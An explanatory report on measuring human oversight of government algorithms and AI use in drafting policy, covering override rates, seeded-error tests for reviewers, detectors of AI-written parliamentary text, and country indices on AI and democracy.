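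In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame for errors that managers and suppliers caused. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before they use a system.

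The best argument for keeping human reviewers comes from Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff need the freedom to override the system because technical faults are always possible. Caseworkers miss many errors, but removing them would let through the errors they do catch. Judges in Virginia also used their discretion to pursue a goal that the risk score did not include.

Green's claim that people can't correct these systems is too broad to apply to all government work, though he does not call for full automation. The successes in Allegheny depended on access to records, training and time, which a legal requirement for human oversight does not supply. Few agencies could currently meet his demand for evidence, because most don't know what share of wrong recommendations their staff catch.

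### Why a 3 per cent override rate can mean almost anything

The obvious figure to publish is the *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that the human reviewer changes. It is easy to calculate, and Boudreaux at RAND includes it among the trends worth watching. If caseworkers at the invented benefits agency change 900 of the 30,000 recommendations they review in a year, the override rate is 3 per cent.

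If the 900 recommendations the caseworkers changed were the only wrong ones, the caseworkers corrected every error. If 3,000 were wrong, they caught at most 30 per cent of the errors, and fewer if some of the recommendations they changed had been right.

| What happened at the invented agency | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones changed | Right ones changed | Override rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
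| Reviewers correct everything | 900 | 900 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| Reviewers catch some errors | 3,000 | 900 | 0 | 3% | 30% |
| Reviewers also change some good advice | 3,000 | 630 | 270 | 3% | 21% |
| Reviewers change only good advice | 3,000 | 0 | 900 | 3% | 0% |

The override rate mixes three quantities: how often the system is wrong (*e*), how often reviewers change a wrong recommendation (*c*), and how often they change a right one (*f*):

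*override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f*

In the third row, *e* is 10 per cent, *c* is 21 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent, which gives 2.1 + 0.9 = 3 per cent. A reader cannot calculate *e*, *c* and *f* from the one published number.

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. A fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent could mean that the software has improved or that caseworkers have given up challenging it. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are improving decisions, either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An agency that told its staff to override more often could easily make worse decisions.

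### Testing reviewers with known errors

A *seeded-error test* measures the missing quantity *c* directly, by counting how many known errors reviewers change. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes the same idea to reveal people who are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions.

The benefits agency could start with closed claims for which several experienced caseworkers independently agree on the right answer. It would remove the names, attach a wrong recommendation to each claim and mix these files with the ordinary work. The errors should resemble those the software makes, such as averaging irregular earnings over the wrong months. The agency would also include closed claims with correct recommendations, to find out how often reviewers change them (*f*). No letters would go out, so no claimant could lose money because of the test.

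Suppose an agency plants 200 errors for reviewers to find, and they change 60 of them. The catch rate is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 20 planted errors and 6 catches, the rate would be the same, but the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to be much use.

The result also helps interpret the override rate. If reviewers changed none of the correct test recommendations, the 900 changes in real cases were probably all corrections. At a catch rate of 30 per cent, that implies about 3,000 wrong recommendations in the year (900 ÷ 0.30), of which reviewers missed about 2,100.

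The agency could also test whether reviewers defer more to software than to people. It could give reviewers the same wrong recommendations, telling some that they came from the software and others that they came from a colleague, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did. If both groups miss 70 per cent of the errors, the agency has a general problem with review, and switching off the software would not solve it.

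### An adjusted automation rate

The agency's ordinary automation rate is 60 per cent, because it counts all 30,000 signed recommendations as human decisions. An *adjusted automation rate* also counts the share of reviewed cases in which an error would have passed. With a catch rate of 30 per cent, the miss rate is 70 per cent:

*adjusted rate = (fully automated + miss rate × reviewed) ÷ all decisions*

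*(60,000 + 0.70 × 30,000) ÷ 100,000 = 81 per cent*

The adjusted rate would equal the ordinary rate of 60 per cent if reviewers caught every error, and would be 90 per cent if they caught none. The margin of error in the test of 200 files alone gives a range of roughly 79 to 83 per cent. These figures come from an illustrative calculation and are not official statistics.

Testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors assumes that they would miss errors in real cases at the same rate. Whether that holds depends heavily on who picks the errors. An agency that wanted a flattering result could plant absurd ones, such as a claimant with an income of €9 million, and a hostile auditor could choose errors that even a specialist would overlook. Publishing the types of error, with a catch rate for each, would make either kind of manipulation easier to spot.

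The calculation also counts a case as decided without a human if an error in it would have gone uncaught, which is its most questionable step. A caseworker who reads a file carefully but misses a subtle mistake counts the same as one who never opens it. Most of the recommendations are right, and a careful caseworker who agrees with a right recommendation has made a decision in the ordinary sense. The 81 per cent is better understood as the share of decisions in which a machine's error would probably reach the claimant. Even that is slightly too broad, since managers may check some of the automated claims afterwards.

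If the agency announces a test week, caseworkers will probably read more closely than usual, and the adjusted rate will look better than it should. The test should therefore run throughout the year at unpredictable times. Staff would know that any file might be a test, and the extra care would become part of how they normally work. If the agency later stopped the tests, it could no longer rely on the old result.

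A reviewer can also catch an error without changing the outcome. A reader who replied to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such tests overlook institutions that act slowly on correct warnings, or refuse to act for fear of liability. Suppose caseworkers flag 60 of the 200 errors, but managers reinstate the software's answer in 20 of those cases. Only 40 corrections would reach a claimant, so the effective miss rate would be 80 per cent and the adjusted rate would rise to 84 per cent. The test therefore has to follow each file until the letter to the claimant would be sent.

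### Time, workload and the authority to disagree

Seeded-error tests are expensive, but most agencies already hold evidence that costs less to use. Their systems usually record when a caseworker opens and signs each file. If a file takes five minutes to read and caseworkers sign half of such files within 30 seconds of opening them, many of those files can't have been read. A few files left open over lunch can raise the average time enough to hide this, so the agency should publish the share of files signed in less time than it takes to read them.

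Workload limits how long reviewers can spend on each claim. Suppose an agency assigns five caseworkers to review 30,000 automated recommendations a year, and each works 1,600 hours. Each caseworker must review 6,000 claims, which leaves an average of 16 minutes per claim, with no allowance for meetings or training. A caseworker who decides 1,000 claims a year without recommendations has 96 minutes for each. Reviewing should be quicker than deciding from scratch, but if the agency's plan allowed only two minutes per claim, an auditor would have good reason to doubt, even before the reviews began, that caseworkers could check the recommendations properly.

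More time does not guarantee better review. The pathology experiment found that harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, and an experienced caseworker may spot in one minute what a new colleague misses in 20. Time and workload figures can flag reviews too short for real scrutiny to be plausible, but a long review is only weak evidence that scrutiny took place.

The authority to disagree is harder to measure, but an auditor can count the steps needed to accept a recommendation and to change it. At the invented agency, accepting one might take a single click, while changing it requires a written reason and a manager's approval. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that such extra work discourages corrections. The auditor can also record how many override requests managers approve, how long they take, and whether caseworkers who often disagree get worse performance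 reviews. If managers approved 95 per cent of requests but took six weeks to decide each one, a caseworker whose claimant was waiting for rent money might reasonably sign the wrong recommendation and advise the claimant to appeal.

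## Evidence of AI in drafting laws, policies and advice

Caseworkers review recommendations under rules that someone else wrote. If a policy adviser at the hypothetical benefits agency asks a language model for a new definition of "income" and the minister adopts it, the wording affects all 100,000 claims a year. The automation rate and the override rate do not change, because both count individual cases.

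Evidence of AI use in drafting could support the claim that AI wrote the text, that it chose which options were considered, or that it changed the result. Most measurements so far address only the first claim. A minister who uses a chatbot to write up a policy they have already settled gives up very little control over it. A minister who picks from three options proposed by a chatbot may give up a good deal, though the result might have been the same without it.

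### Estimating AI's share of a collection

Language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose "underscores" appears in 2 per cent of the sentences that a ministry's press officers write, and in 12 per cent of those that a model writes in the same style. If 4 per cent of the sentences in this year's press releases contain it, AI's share of the sentences, *α*, follows from:

*4 = 2 × (1 − α) + 12 × α*

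The answer is 20 per cent. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method of this kind. It compares a collection of documents with human and AI-generated text and finds the mixture of the two that fits best. The share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed is called *α*.

The arithmetic is much less useful for a single document. A press release of 20 sentences would contain "underscores" 0.4 times on average if a person wrote it and 2.4 times if a model did, so one appearance could easily come from either. Over 10,000 sentences, chance variations largely cancel out, and the margin of error around the 20 per cent estimate shrinks to about 4 percentage points. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic* (2025) applies the method to research papers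 and likewise treats the result as an estimate for a group of papers, not for any one of them.

Using a large collection of documents does not remove errors that affect all of them. If a new minister favoured the word "underscores", the estimate of AI use would rise even if nobody used AI. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) checks for one such error, a change in which papers the database covers, by also counting words for colours. The use of colour words hardly changed while phrases typical of AI became more common.

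Liang and colleagues applied their method to 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. The estimated AI share rose from 3.1 per cent in early 2023 to 10.1 per cent that summer and 13.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. They tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions. It estimated an AI share of 2.5 per cent when there was no AI text, and 13.1 per cent when the true share was 10 per cent. The estimates were 2.5 to 3.2 points too high at every level tested, although the stated margins of error were only 0.2 or 0.3 points. If the UN figures were corrected for this, the AI share would start near zero and end at about 11 per cent.

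The method also misses AI text that people have edited heavily, so the researchers suggest treating their figures as a lower bound. The UN estimate is good evidence that staff had begun to use AI for public communication, but it is two years old, and a press officer could have rewritten any of the releases before publication.

### Parliaments and ministries

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied documents closer to government decisions. They trained a program to distinguish older parliamentary texts from versions that language models had written using summaries of those texts. They then ran it on 4,209 written statements from the British parliament, which ministers mostly use to announce or report on policy, and 13,565 Swedish motions, in which members propose what parliament should do.

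The program classified 2.1 per cent of the British statements from the first four months of 2026 as AI-written, up from 0.1 per cent in 2021. For Swedish motions, the share rose from 0.03 per cent in the 2021–22 session to 6.5 per cent in 2025–26. The researchers also tested each paragraph separately and counted any text with at least one flagged paragraph. By that measure, Britain rather than Sweden seems to use AI more, with latest figures of 15.5 per cent and 9.4 per cent respectively.

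The paragraph results need more caution. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, yet 2.4 per cent of British statements that year had a flagged paragraph. The share rose to 3.5 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month, so ordinary changes in subject or style can probably move it by about a percentage point. If the 2021 error rate still held in 2026, up to 15 of every 100 flagged statements would be false alarms, and nobody could tell which. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) mentions just one error in the test on older motions and reports that almost one in ten recent motions contained AI text. The first figure comes from the test of whole texts and the second from the less reliable paragraph test.

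Suvanto and colleagues also searched for chatbot names and related terms and found no text that disclosed the use of AI, so a count based on politicians' own disclosures would have been zero.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) compared ten series of American and Chinese public documents, containing 3,068 documents in all. It used a commercial AI-text detector from Pangram, which also helped fund the work. The amount of AI text detected was near zero in all ten series in 2021. By early 2026, it was statistically significant in four, including publications of China's internet regulator and *Military Review*, a US Army journal.

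They found no sign of AI in the two American sources closest to policymaking: news from the White House science office and documents mentioning AI in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. But the science office's sample for 2026 contained only five documents. When a detector finds nothing in five randomly chosen documents, the true share with AI text could still be as high as 45 per cent. The Federal Register sample had 86 documents, which lowers the upper limit to about 3 per cent, so that result is more informative, at least about rules that mention AI.

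In the United States Congress, AI text is concentrated in low-stakes material. For the blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of all bills since 2023 through Pangram's detector. The results showed that AI had largely written about 3 per cent of floor speeches and 26 per cent of "extensions of remarks", a section where members can insert almost anything, often congratulations to constituents. Decker trusts the detector to produce practically no false alarms. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which used an open Pangram detector on web pages, corrects the raw results because they were substantially too high for the years before chatbots.

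| Texts | What researchers measured | Before chatbots | Latest figure | Who could still rewrite or reject the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN country teams' press releases | Share of sentences | 2.5% in a test with no AI text | 13.7% (late 2024) | UN staff |
| British written statements | Texts with a flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% (2026) | The minister; parliament can question it afterwards |
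| Swedish motions | Texts with a flagged paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% (2025–26) | The member, then parliament by vote |
| Chinese internet regulator | Average share of each document | Near zero | 13%, range 7 to 19% (2026) | Senior officials |
| *Military Review* | Average share of each document | Near zero | 10%, range 4 to 17% (2026) | The writer and editors |
| US extensions of remarks | Texts largely written by AI | Not given | 26% | The member; nobody votes on them |

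Simpler signs of AI use, such as punctuation and word choice, are easier to count but harder to interpret. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, found that unspaced long dashes were 1.55 times as frequent in congressional press releases in 2023–2025 as in 2021–2022, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.93. Most of the rise came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Staff may have started to use AI more that year, but new writing software or a new house style could also have added dashes. *How does congressmember use AI*, a forum post that tracks typical AI words in speeches, notes that their rise cannot prove AI use. A member who reads a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary.

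### What officials say they do

Surveys can cover uses that leave no trace in a published text, such as asking a chatbot for the arguments against a proposal. The figure most relevant to influence comes from a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27 per cent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. But "informs" could mean anything from checking a date to adopting a position, and people do not always know what changed their minds.

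Other surveys ask something different, so their percentages do not form a trend:

- **Use at work.** In a Hoover Institution survey, 25 per cent of civil servants used generative AI and 16 per cent did so at least weekly, according to CDO Magazine's *1 in 4 Civil Servants Use GenAI, Adoption To Surge* (2024). The Hoover Institution adds that the first uses were mainly drafting and editing, and that senior staff had taken it up most.
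- **Time saved.** About 26 per cent of British civil servants told the government's own staff survey that AI saves them more than an hour a week, as Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports. In the department responsible for science and technology, the share saving at least an hour was 57 per cent, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*.
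- **Use or hope.** In a survey of 2,067 British civil servants, 72 per cent had introduced AI to improve their team's work or would like to, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*. The figure does not separate those who had from those who wished they could.
- **Errors.** More than half of British public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs used generative AI, and over 40 per cent had met errors it caused, according to Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025).

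The time-saving question is a poor measure of AI's influence. An adviser who spends ten minutes a week asking a chatbot which options to put to the minister would answer that it saves less than an hour. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) describes a more useful questionnaire, completed by 3,362 public-sector workers in several countries in March 2025. It has separate questions on decision-support systems and generative AI, and respondents who have used generative AI report which tasks they use it for.

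People may also hide their use of AI, especially if their employer has not approved the tool. David Black told Civil Service World that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. In a survey of 900 members of New Zealand's Public Service Association, a union, 94 per cent said they had started using AI on their own initiative, the NZ Herald reports. Some 58 per cent had not been told what they must keep out of public chatbots. An official who is unsure whether a use is allowed has good reason not to mention it, even in a survey that promises anonymity.

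Survey researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. At the invented benefits agency, half the staff would see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and report only how many are true. The other half would see the same four plus "I put a work document into an unapproved chatbot." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 per cent of staff have done so, although no individual has admitted it. The method needs a large sample because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation.

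### From a draft to a law

Documented cases show more about who still checks the text. In August 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, submitted a summary for the annual defence bill that began with a garbled line, a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a member of staff had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. Luna responded that "most staff use it". Evidently nobody had read the summary closely before the office submitted it. The summary had no legal force, and Congress could still reject whatever it described, but members often have time to read only a summary.

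Bills pass through a stronger check, because lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel, who draft bills for members, can rewrite the proposals they receive, members can refuse to sponsor them, and Congress can vote them down. Members' offices and outside groups increasingly use AI to write the proposals they send to the office, and many of these are full of errors. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) describes the strain, based on accounts from eight current and former officials. Repairing bad drafts leaves the lawyers less time for other bills.

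TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026) traces the decline in drafting expertise back several decades, to before AI was used in drafting. It cites interviews published by Oei and Osofsky in 2019, in which government tax lawyers described an older division of labour where members of Congress and their staff made the main policy choices and a small group of specialists turned them into law. With fewer such specialists, Congress would be more likely to miss a definition that a model got wrong or that a lobbyist slipped in.

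Executive agencies also write binding rules. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's lawyers could rewrite such a draft. US agencies must also normally publish a proposed rule and respond to significant public comments, and courts or Congress can overturn the final version. These safeguards are much stronger than requiring a caseworker's signature, but they help only after someone affected by a badly drafted safety rule notices the problem.

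In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help draft laws and to suggest amendments based on data about their effects. The government said this could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. A system that suggests which laws to amend would help choose the options as well as draft the text. The country's leaders could keep full control of its laws by rejecting any suggestion they disliked, but voters would still have little control over those laws, because only half the members of the Federal National Council are elected and its role is mainly advisory.

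### Sorting what the public says

Governments also use AI to read what citizens write to them. The British government's Consult tool groups free-text answers to a public consultation by theme. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The British government said in 2025 that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. Officials reviewed the themes and could change them, and ministers did not have to follow the responses.

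High overall accuracy can hide a serious omission. Suppose a tool puts 1,900 of 2,000 responses under the right theme, making it 95 per cent accurate. Officials still get a fair picture if the 100 misplaced responses are spread evenly, but if all 100 came from disabled people who raised the same objection, that objection disappears from the summary. A useful test would therefore include published figures for the share of relevant responses the tool found for each theme. People would also read a random sample of the original responses to look for themes the tool missed altogether.

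This kind of omission seems to happen with summaries of political debate. Best AI Tools' *Brussels runs on summaries and AI is now writing them* describes a University College Dublin study that found consistent biases by party and position in AI summaries of European Parliament debates. Some speakers were more likely than others to be left out. Anyone can compare a summary with the published debate, but an official who reads only the summary would not know whose argument was missing. The study bears more directly on the second claim than a word count can, because what a summary leaves out affects which arguments and options its readers consider. It does not show that any official decided differently as a result.

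### Who sets the model's defaults

A summary or draft also depends on instructions that the agency may never have seen. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (working draft, March 2026) that buying a frontier model, one of the most capable available, can shift choices about values from elected officials to the model's developer.

Developers write a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets out what a model should refuse and how it should handle sensitive subjects. A government that buys the model for its abilities also gets those choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this with older forms of dependence, such as reliance on the SWIFT network for international payments. A country cut off from SWIFT knows it is under pressure, whereas a ministry whose AI adviser routinely treats one kind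 of policy as more reasonable may not notice the influence. The problem would arise even if the model worked exactly as its developer intended.

They also give reasons why the effect may be limited. Agencies can often add their own instructions or retrain a model, and some can run open models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Developers also change their specifications under political and market pressure. But adapting a model takes skill, and an agency without it will probably keep the defaults. Even a group of countries that adapted an open model together would have to decide whose values to put in it.

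The argument is plausible, but it identifies a possible channel of influence and does not measure how much influence has occurred. Ministries have long bought advice from consultants with views of their own, but one model could advise many ministries at once. An indicator would have to establish how widely this happens. For each system, a government could record who wrote its instructions, at the developer and at the agency, and who can change them. It should also record whether the agency learns of changes in advance, because a minister's approval of one version means little if the developer can later change the defaults without telling anyone.

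Agencies that depend on one AI supplier are hard to count because some use its model through other companies. Suppose seven of ten ministries buy a model directly from one developer, and two others buy drafting software from contractors who use the same model. A list of direct contracts would put dependence on that developer at 70 per cent, but the true figure is 90. To count accurately, governments would have to require contractors to name the underlying model. They would also have to ask what each ministry uses it for, since a ministry that only corrects spelling with it depends on it much less than one that uses it to draft policy options.

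A government could test whether the defaults matter by asking several models the same policy questions, with and without the agency's own instructions. If every version lists much the same options, the choice of supplier matters little for those questions. If one model regularly leaves out tax rises or a change in eligibility, ministers should know before they rely on it.

### Looking for an effect on the result

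Decker tested whether AI had changed the political content of speeches and bills in Congress. He had Claude, a language model, rate them on five scales, including social and economic ideology. Speeches written with AI were more socially progressive than others, even after he allowed for the member's own ideology, and the difference was about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. The difference was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions, not substantive legislation. Members who used AI did not introduce more bills once he allowed for how many they had introduced before.

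Decker's conclusion that AI has had no effect on policy is too strong. An ideology score would not change if a model moved an income limit by €50 or defined "household" badly, but either change could decide thousands of claims. A commenter from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI in Congress, adds that counts of bills don't measure effects on oversight, the quality of legislation or help for constituents. The work is also preliminary, and Decker withdrew another result, on whether staff carried AI use from office to office, after finding a mistake in his analysis.

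Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, but most have been done outside government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite one by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people who wrote with help from a language model that favoured one opinion moved their own stated views towards that opinion. This suggests a drafting tool can influence the person who supposedly controls it. Advisers who know their subject and have to defend a draft to colleagues may be harder to sway.

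The invented benefits agency could look for such an effect directly. Its advisers would write down the options they already had in mind before opening a chatbot, to show which ones the AI added. To learn whether AI changed decisions, the agency could take 40 policy questions and have advisers use AI on 20 chosen at random. Suppose the minister then tightened the rules in 12 of those 20 cases, but in only 6 of the 20 where advisers worked without AI. The difference would be 30 percentage points, but the margin of error would be about 29 points. One agency makes too few policy decisions a year for a clear answer, so several would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

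## Country indices and how their scores are built

Trials inside agencies are slow, and each covers only a few kinds of decision, so anyone ranking whole countries is more likely to use a composite index. The indices that cover AI and democracy mostly measure things related to the handover of decisions to machines, rather than the handover itself. For example, some score how exposed a democracy is to harm from AI, and others score how ready its officials are to use it.

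### From a concept to a score

Many index builders follow a 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, lists the handbook's ten steps. Builders define the concept and choose the data. They fill in missing values, examine how the indicators relate to one another and put them on a common scale. They then weight and combine the indicators, and test how much the result depends on their choices. Finally, they return to the data to see what drives the scores, compare the index with other measures and present the results.

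Suppose researchers want to rank countries by how well parliaments control the software that decides benefit claims. They define control as the ability to find out how the software decides and to change it. They measure the first by the share of the software's rules that the benefits agency has explained to parliament, and the second by the number of days the agency needs to carry out a change parliament orders.

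The definition of control probably matters more than any later step. If the researchers had defined it as a caseworker's signature on every decision, they would have collected different data, and a country whose caseworkers sign without reading could have ranked first.

Some countries will not have published both figures. Researchers can sometimes estimate a missing figure from the years on either side, so a country with 40 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025 would get 45 per cent for 2024. That is reasonable for something that changes slowly, but not if the agency replaced its software in 2024. Researchers could instead leave the missing indicator out of the country's average, but a country could then raise its score by withholding data. For example, a country with scores of 80, 80 and 20 on three indicators could raise its average from 60 to 80 by not publishing the data for the third.

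Nobody can sensibly average a percentage with a number of days, so the researchers convert both to a scale from 0 to 100. A common method, *min-max scaling*, places each country between the worst and the best in the group:

*score = 100 × (country's value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)*

Min-max scores show how a country compares with the others in the sample, so they are a poor guide to how much control its parliament has in absolute terms. Suppose the fastest country carries out a change in 30 days and scores 100, while the slowest takes 530 days and scores 0. A country that takes 130 days then scores 80. If the researchers add a country that takes 1,030 days, the score of the 130-day country rises to 90, although nothing there has changed.

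### When the formula decides the ranking

The researchers still have to combine the two scores, either with an arithmetic mean, which adds them and divides by two, or with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root. Country A's agency has explained nearly all its rules to parliament but takes a very long time to change any of them. Country B's agency is mediocre at both.

| | Rules explained | Speed of change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
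|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Country B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With the same data, Country A ranks first under the arithmetic mean and Country B under the geometric mean. A high score fully offsets a low one in an arithmetic mean but only partly in a geometric mean, which is zero if either score is zero.

The better formula depends on the concept being measured. If a parliament needs both knowledge and the power to act before it has any real control, then Country A's parliament has little control, and the geometric mean describes it better. But in an index of how pleasant a city is, good parks might fairly make up for bad buses.

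The choice of weights also affects the ranking. With the arithmetic mean, Country A stays ahead only if explanation has more than about 44 per cent of the weight. At 40 per cent, Country A scores 42 and drops behind. A *sensitivity test* repeats the calculation with other weights, formulas and ways of handling gaps in the data to show how far each country moves in the ranking. Readers who see only the final ranking cannot tell how much a country's position depends on these choices.

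### Exposure to AI-amplified backsliding

CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, scores 27 countries on their exposure to democratic backsliding (the gradual weakening of democratic institutions) that AI could make worse. A high score means low exposure. Its developers chose five drivers that have historically come before a move towards authoritarian rule: economic inequality, a degraded information environment, splits within the elite, weak state capacity and polarisation. They measured these with 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 on the health of democracy, and used min-max scaling to make the indicators comparable.

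CORDA scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies. This is weak evidence that democracy protects a country against AI, because three quarters of the indicators measure the health of democracy. The developers included them so that an authoritarian state would lose more points than a democracy with the same AI capability. They reasoned that even fairly basic AI is dangerous where power is already concentrated. That may be right, but it is an assumption built into the scores, so the ranking cannot confirm it.

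The developers combined the drivers with an arithmetic mean, mainly for simplicity. The ranking barely changed when they tried other weights, scales and ways of filling gaps, but it did change with a geometric mean. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because its polarisation score was weak compared with its other scores. Polarisation is also the driver that most needs more work, because its indicators fit together least well and the developers suspect that it may cut across the other four.

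CORDA also leaves missing indicators out of a country's average, so a country can raise its score by not reporting data, as in the earlier example. The developers reduce the problem by limiting missing data to 30 per cent, and they acknowledge the choice as a limitation.

The most important gap for studying who makes government decisions is in the state capacity driver. The developers defined the risk as AI outpacing regulators, which leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch. A president could replace thousands of officials with software that only the president controlled, and the country would not directly lose any points. The developers want to include this danger in later versions, but they say it is hard to turn into indicators because so much depends on how a government deploys a system.

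They also defend measuring exposure instead of damage, because a warning that comes after the damage is of little use if a loss of democracy through AI would be harder to reverse than earlier losses. But nobody can yet check an early warning against events. A country with a low score and no backsliding might have been lucky, or the index might be wrong about it.

### Indices of power and alignment

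Kim and colleagues propose an AI Power Disparity Index, which would track how power is distributed among the groups that shape AI. They have developed the concept but have not yet applied it to data. They explicitly chose to measure the power of groups of people and organisations rather than the power of algorithms, so even a finished index would not show how many decisions software makes.

The concept builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's view of power as a relation between two actors. Kim and colleagues would describe each relation by what the powerful actor has (its *bases*), how it uses them (its *means*), which of the other actor's actions it can affect (the *scope*), and how much more likely it makes those actions (the *degree*). They would add what one side gives up to exert influence and what the other gives up to comply. A technology company, for example, may have expertise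 as a base and lobbying as a means. If its lobbying makes a government much more likely to pass a favourable law, the degree is high.

Kim and colleagues begin with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each could have power over each of the others, which gives 12 relations. A high value for a relation would mean that one group has a great deal of power over the other. They warn against combining these values into a single figure for a company's "total power", because money and legal authority may not be comparable. They would ask panels of experts from all four groups to agree on the indicators over several anonymous rounds, partly so that participants from large companies could not dominate the discussion.

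The index could eventually help explain why a benefits agency cannot change its own software. If the technology sector had growing power over government, for instance because few officials understood the systems they had bought, an agency would be more likely to end up with a formula its minister could not explain. But a government-wide average would not show which agency had the problem. A ministry that builds its own software would get the same score as one that depends entirely on a contractor.

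A different index, the Algorithmic Alignment Index, compares countries by whose approach to AI they follow. Guerrero-Sierra, De la Peña and Rojas Mora (2025), in *Algocracias y crisis de legitimidad*, score 35 countries from 0 to 1 on their closeness to the European Union, the United States and China. Each of the three scores uses three indicators:

- **European Union.** Votes on United Nations resolutions about digital privacy, EU recognition of the country's data protection rules, and membership of international frameworks on AI and data.
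- **United States.** A score for how ready the government is to use AI, support for an initiative on free data flows, and digital trade agreements.
- **China.** State control of the internet, links to bodies such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and official support for "digital sovereignty".

A high score means that a country resembles one of the three powers. It does not measure democracy, but Guerrero-Sierra and colleagues also compare the scores with the Economist's Democracy Index. Countries closer to the EU tend to be more democratic, and those closer to China less so. Some link with China's model was almost certain, because one of its three indicators is a lack of internet freedom, and democracies generally interfere less with the internet. For the American model, the relation dips among weaker democracies and rises again among stronger ones, which hardly supports the abstract's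 claim that closeness to the United States tends to go with lower legitimacy. The researchers describe all these patterns as associations, not effects.

They present the index as a contribution to the study of *algocracy*, or rule through automated decision systems, but none of the nine indicators records an automated decision. EU recognition of a country's data protection rules is some evidence about its law, but it doesn't show whether the country's tax office lets a computer reject claims.

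The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, scores countries on how well their AI policies and practices match democratic values. The method is closer to the coding of statutes described earlier than to a count of decisions. It has a similar weakness, since a government can adopt good principles and still be unable to say what its software does.

### Grading one decision or one arrangement at a time

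The Democracy Levels framework does locate decisions. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade how much power over a particular kind of decision has moved from a "unilateral authority", which can decide without anyone's approval, to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They had decisions about AI in mind, such as what rules a chatbot should follow, but the levels also fit the invented benefits agency's formula for irregular earnings:

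| Level | Who would settle the formula |
|---|---|
| L0 | The minister alone |
| L1 | The minister, after asking a citizens' panel for advice |
| L2 | The panel, unless the minister amends or vetoes its text under rules set in advance |
| L3 | The panel, with no veto, provided its formula is workable |
| L4 | As at L3, but a panel meets automatically, for example whenever the agency replaces its software |
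| L5 | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how to use such panels |

A higher level means that a democratic process has more of the power. Each decision gets its own level, so a ministry can be at L0 for one decision and L3 for another, and the low level isn't hidden in an average. The framework can also distinguish between the two invented countries with the same automation rate. A parliamentary committee had the formula rewritten in only one of them, so the two formulas are at different levels if the assessor counts the committee as a democratic process.

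A higher level is not always better, because a binding decision by a badly informed panel could easily be worse than a minister's. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, such as whether the participants represent the public, understand the issue and can resist manipulation. Applying the framework also means examining each decision in turn, which is manageable for one formula but would be a huge task for a whole government. The framework covers only who sets the rules, so an agency could reach L5 on its formula even if caseworkers signed every recommendation without reading it.

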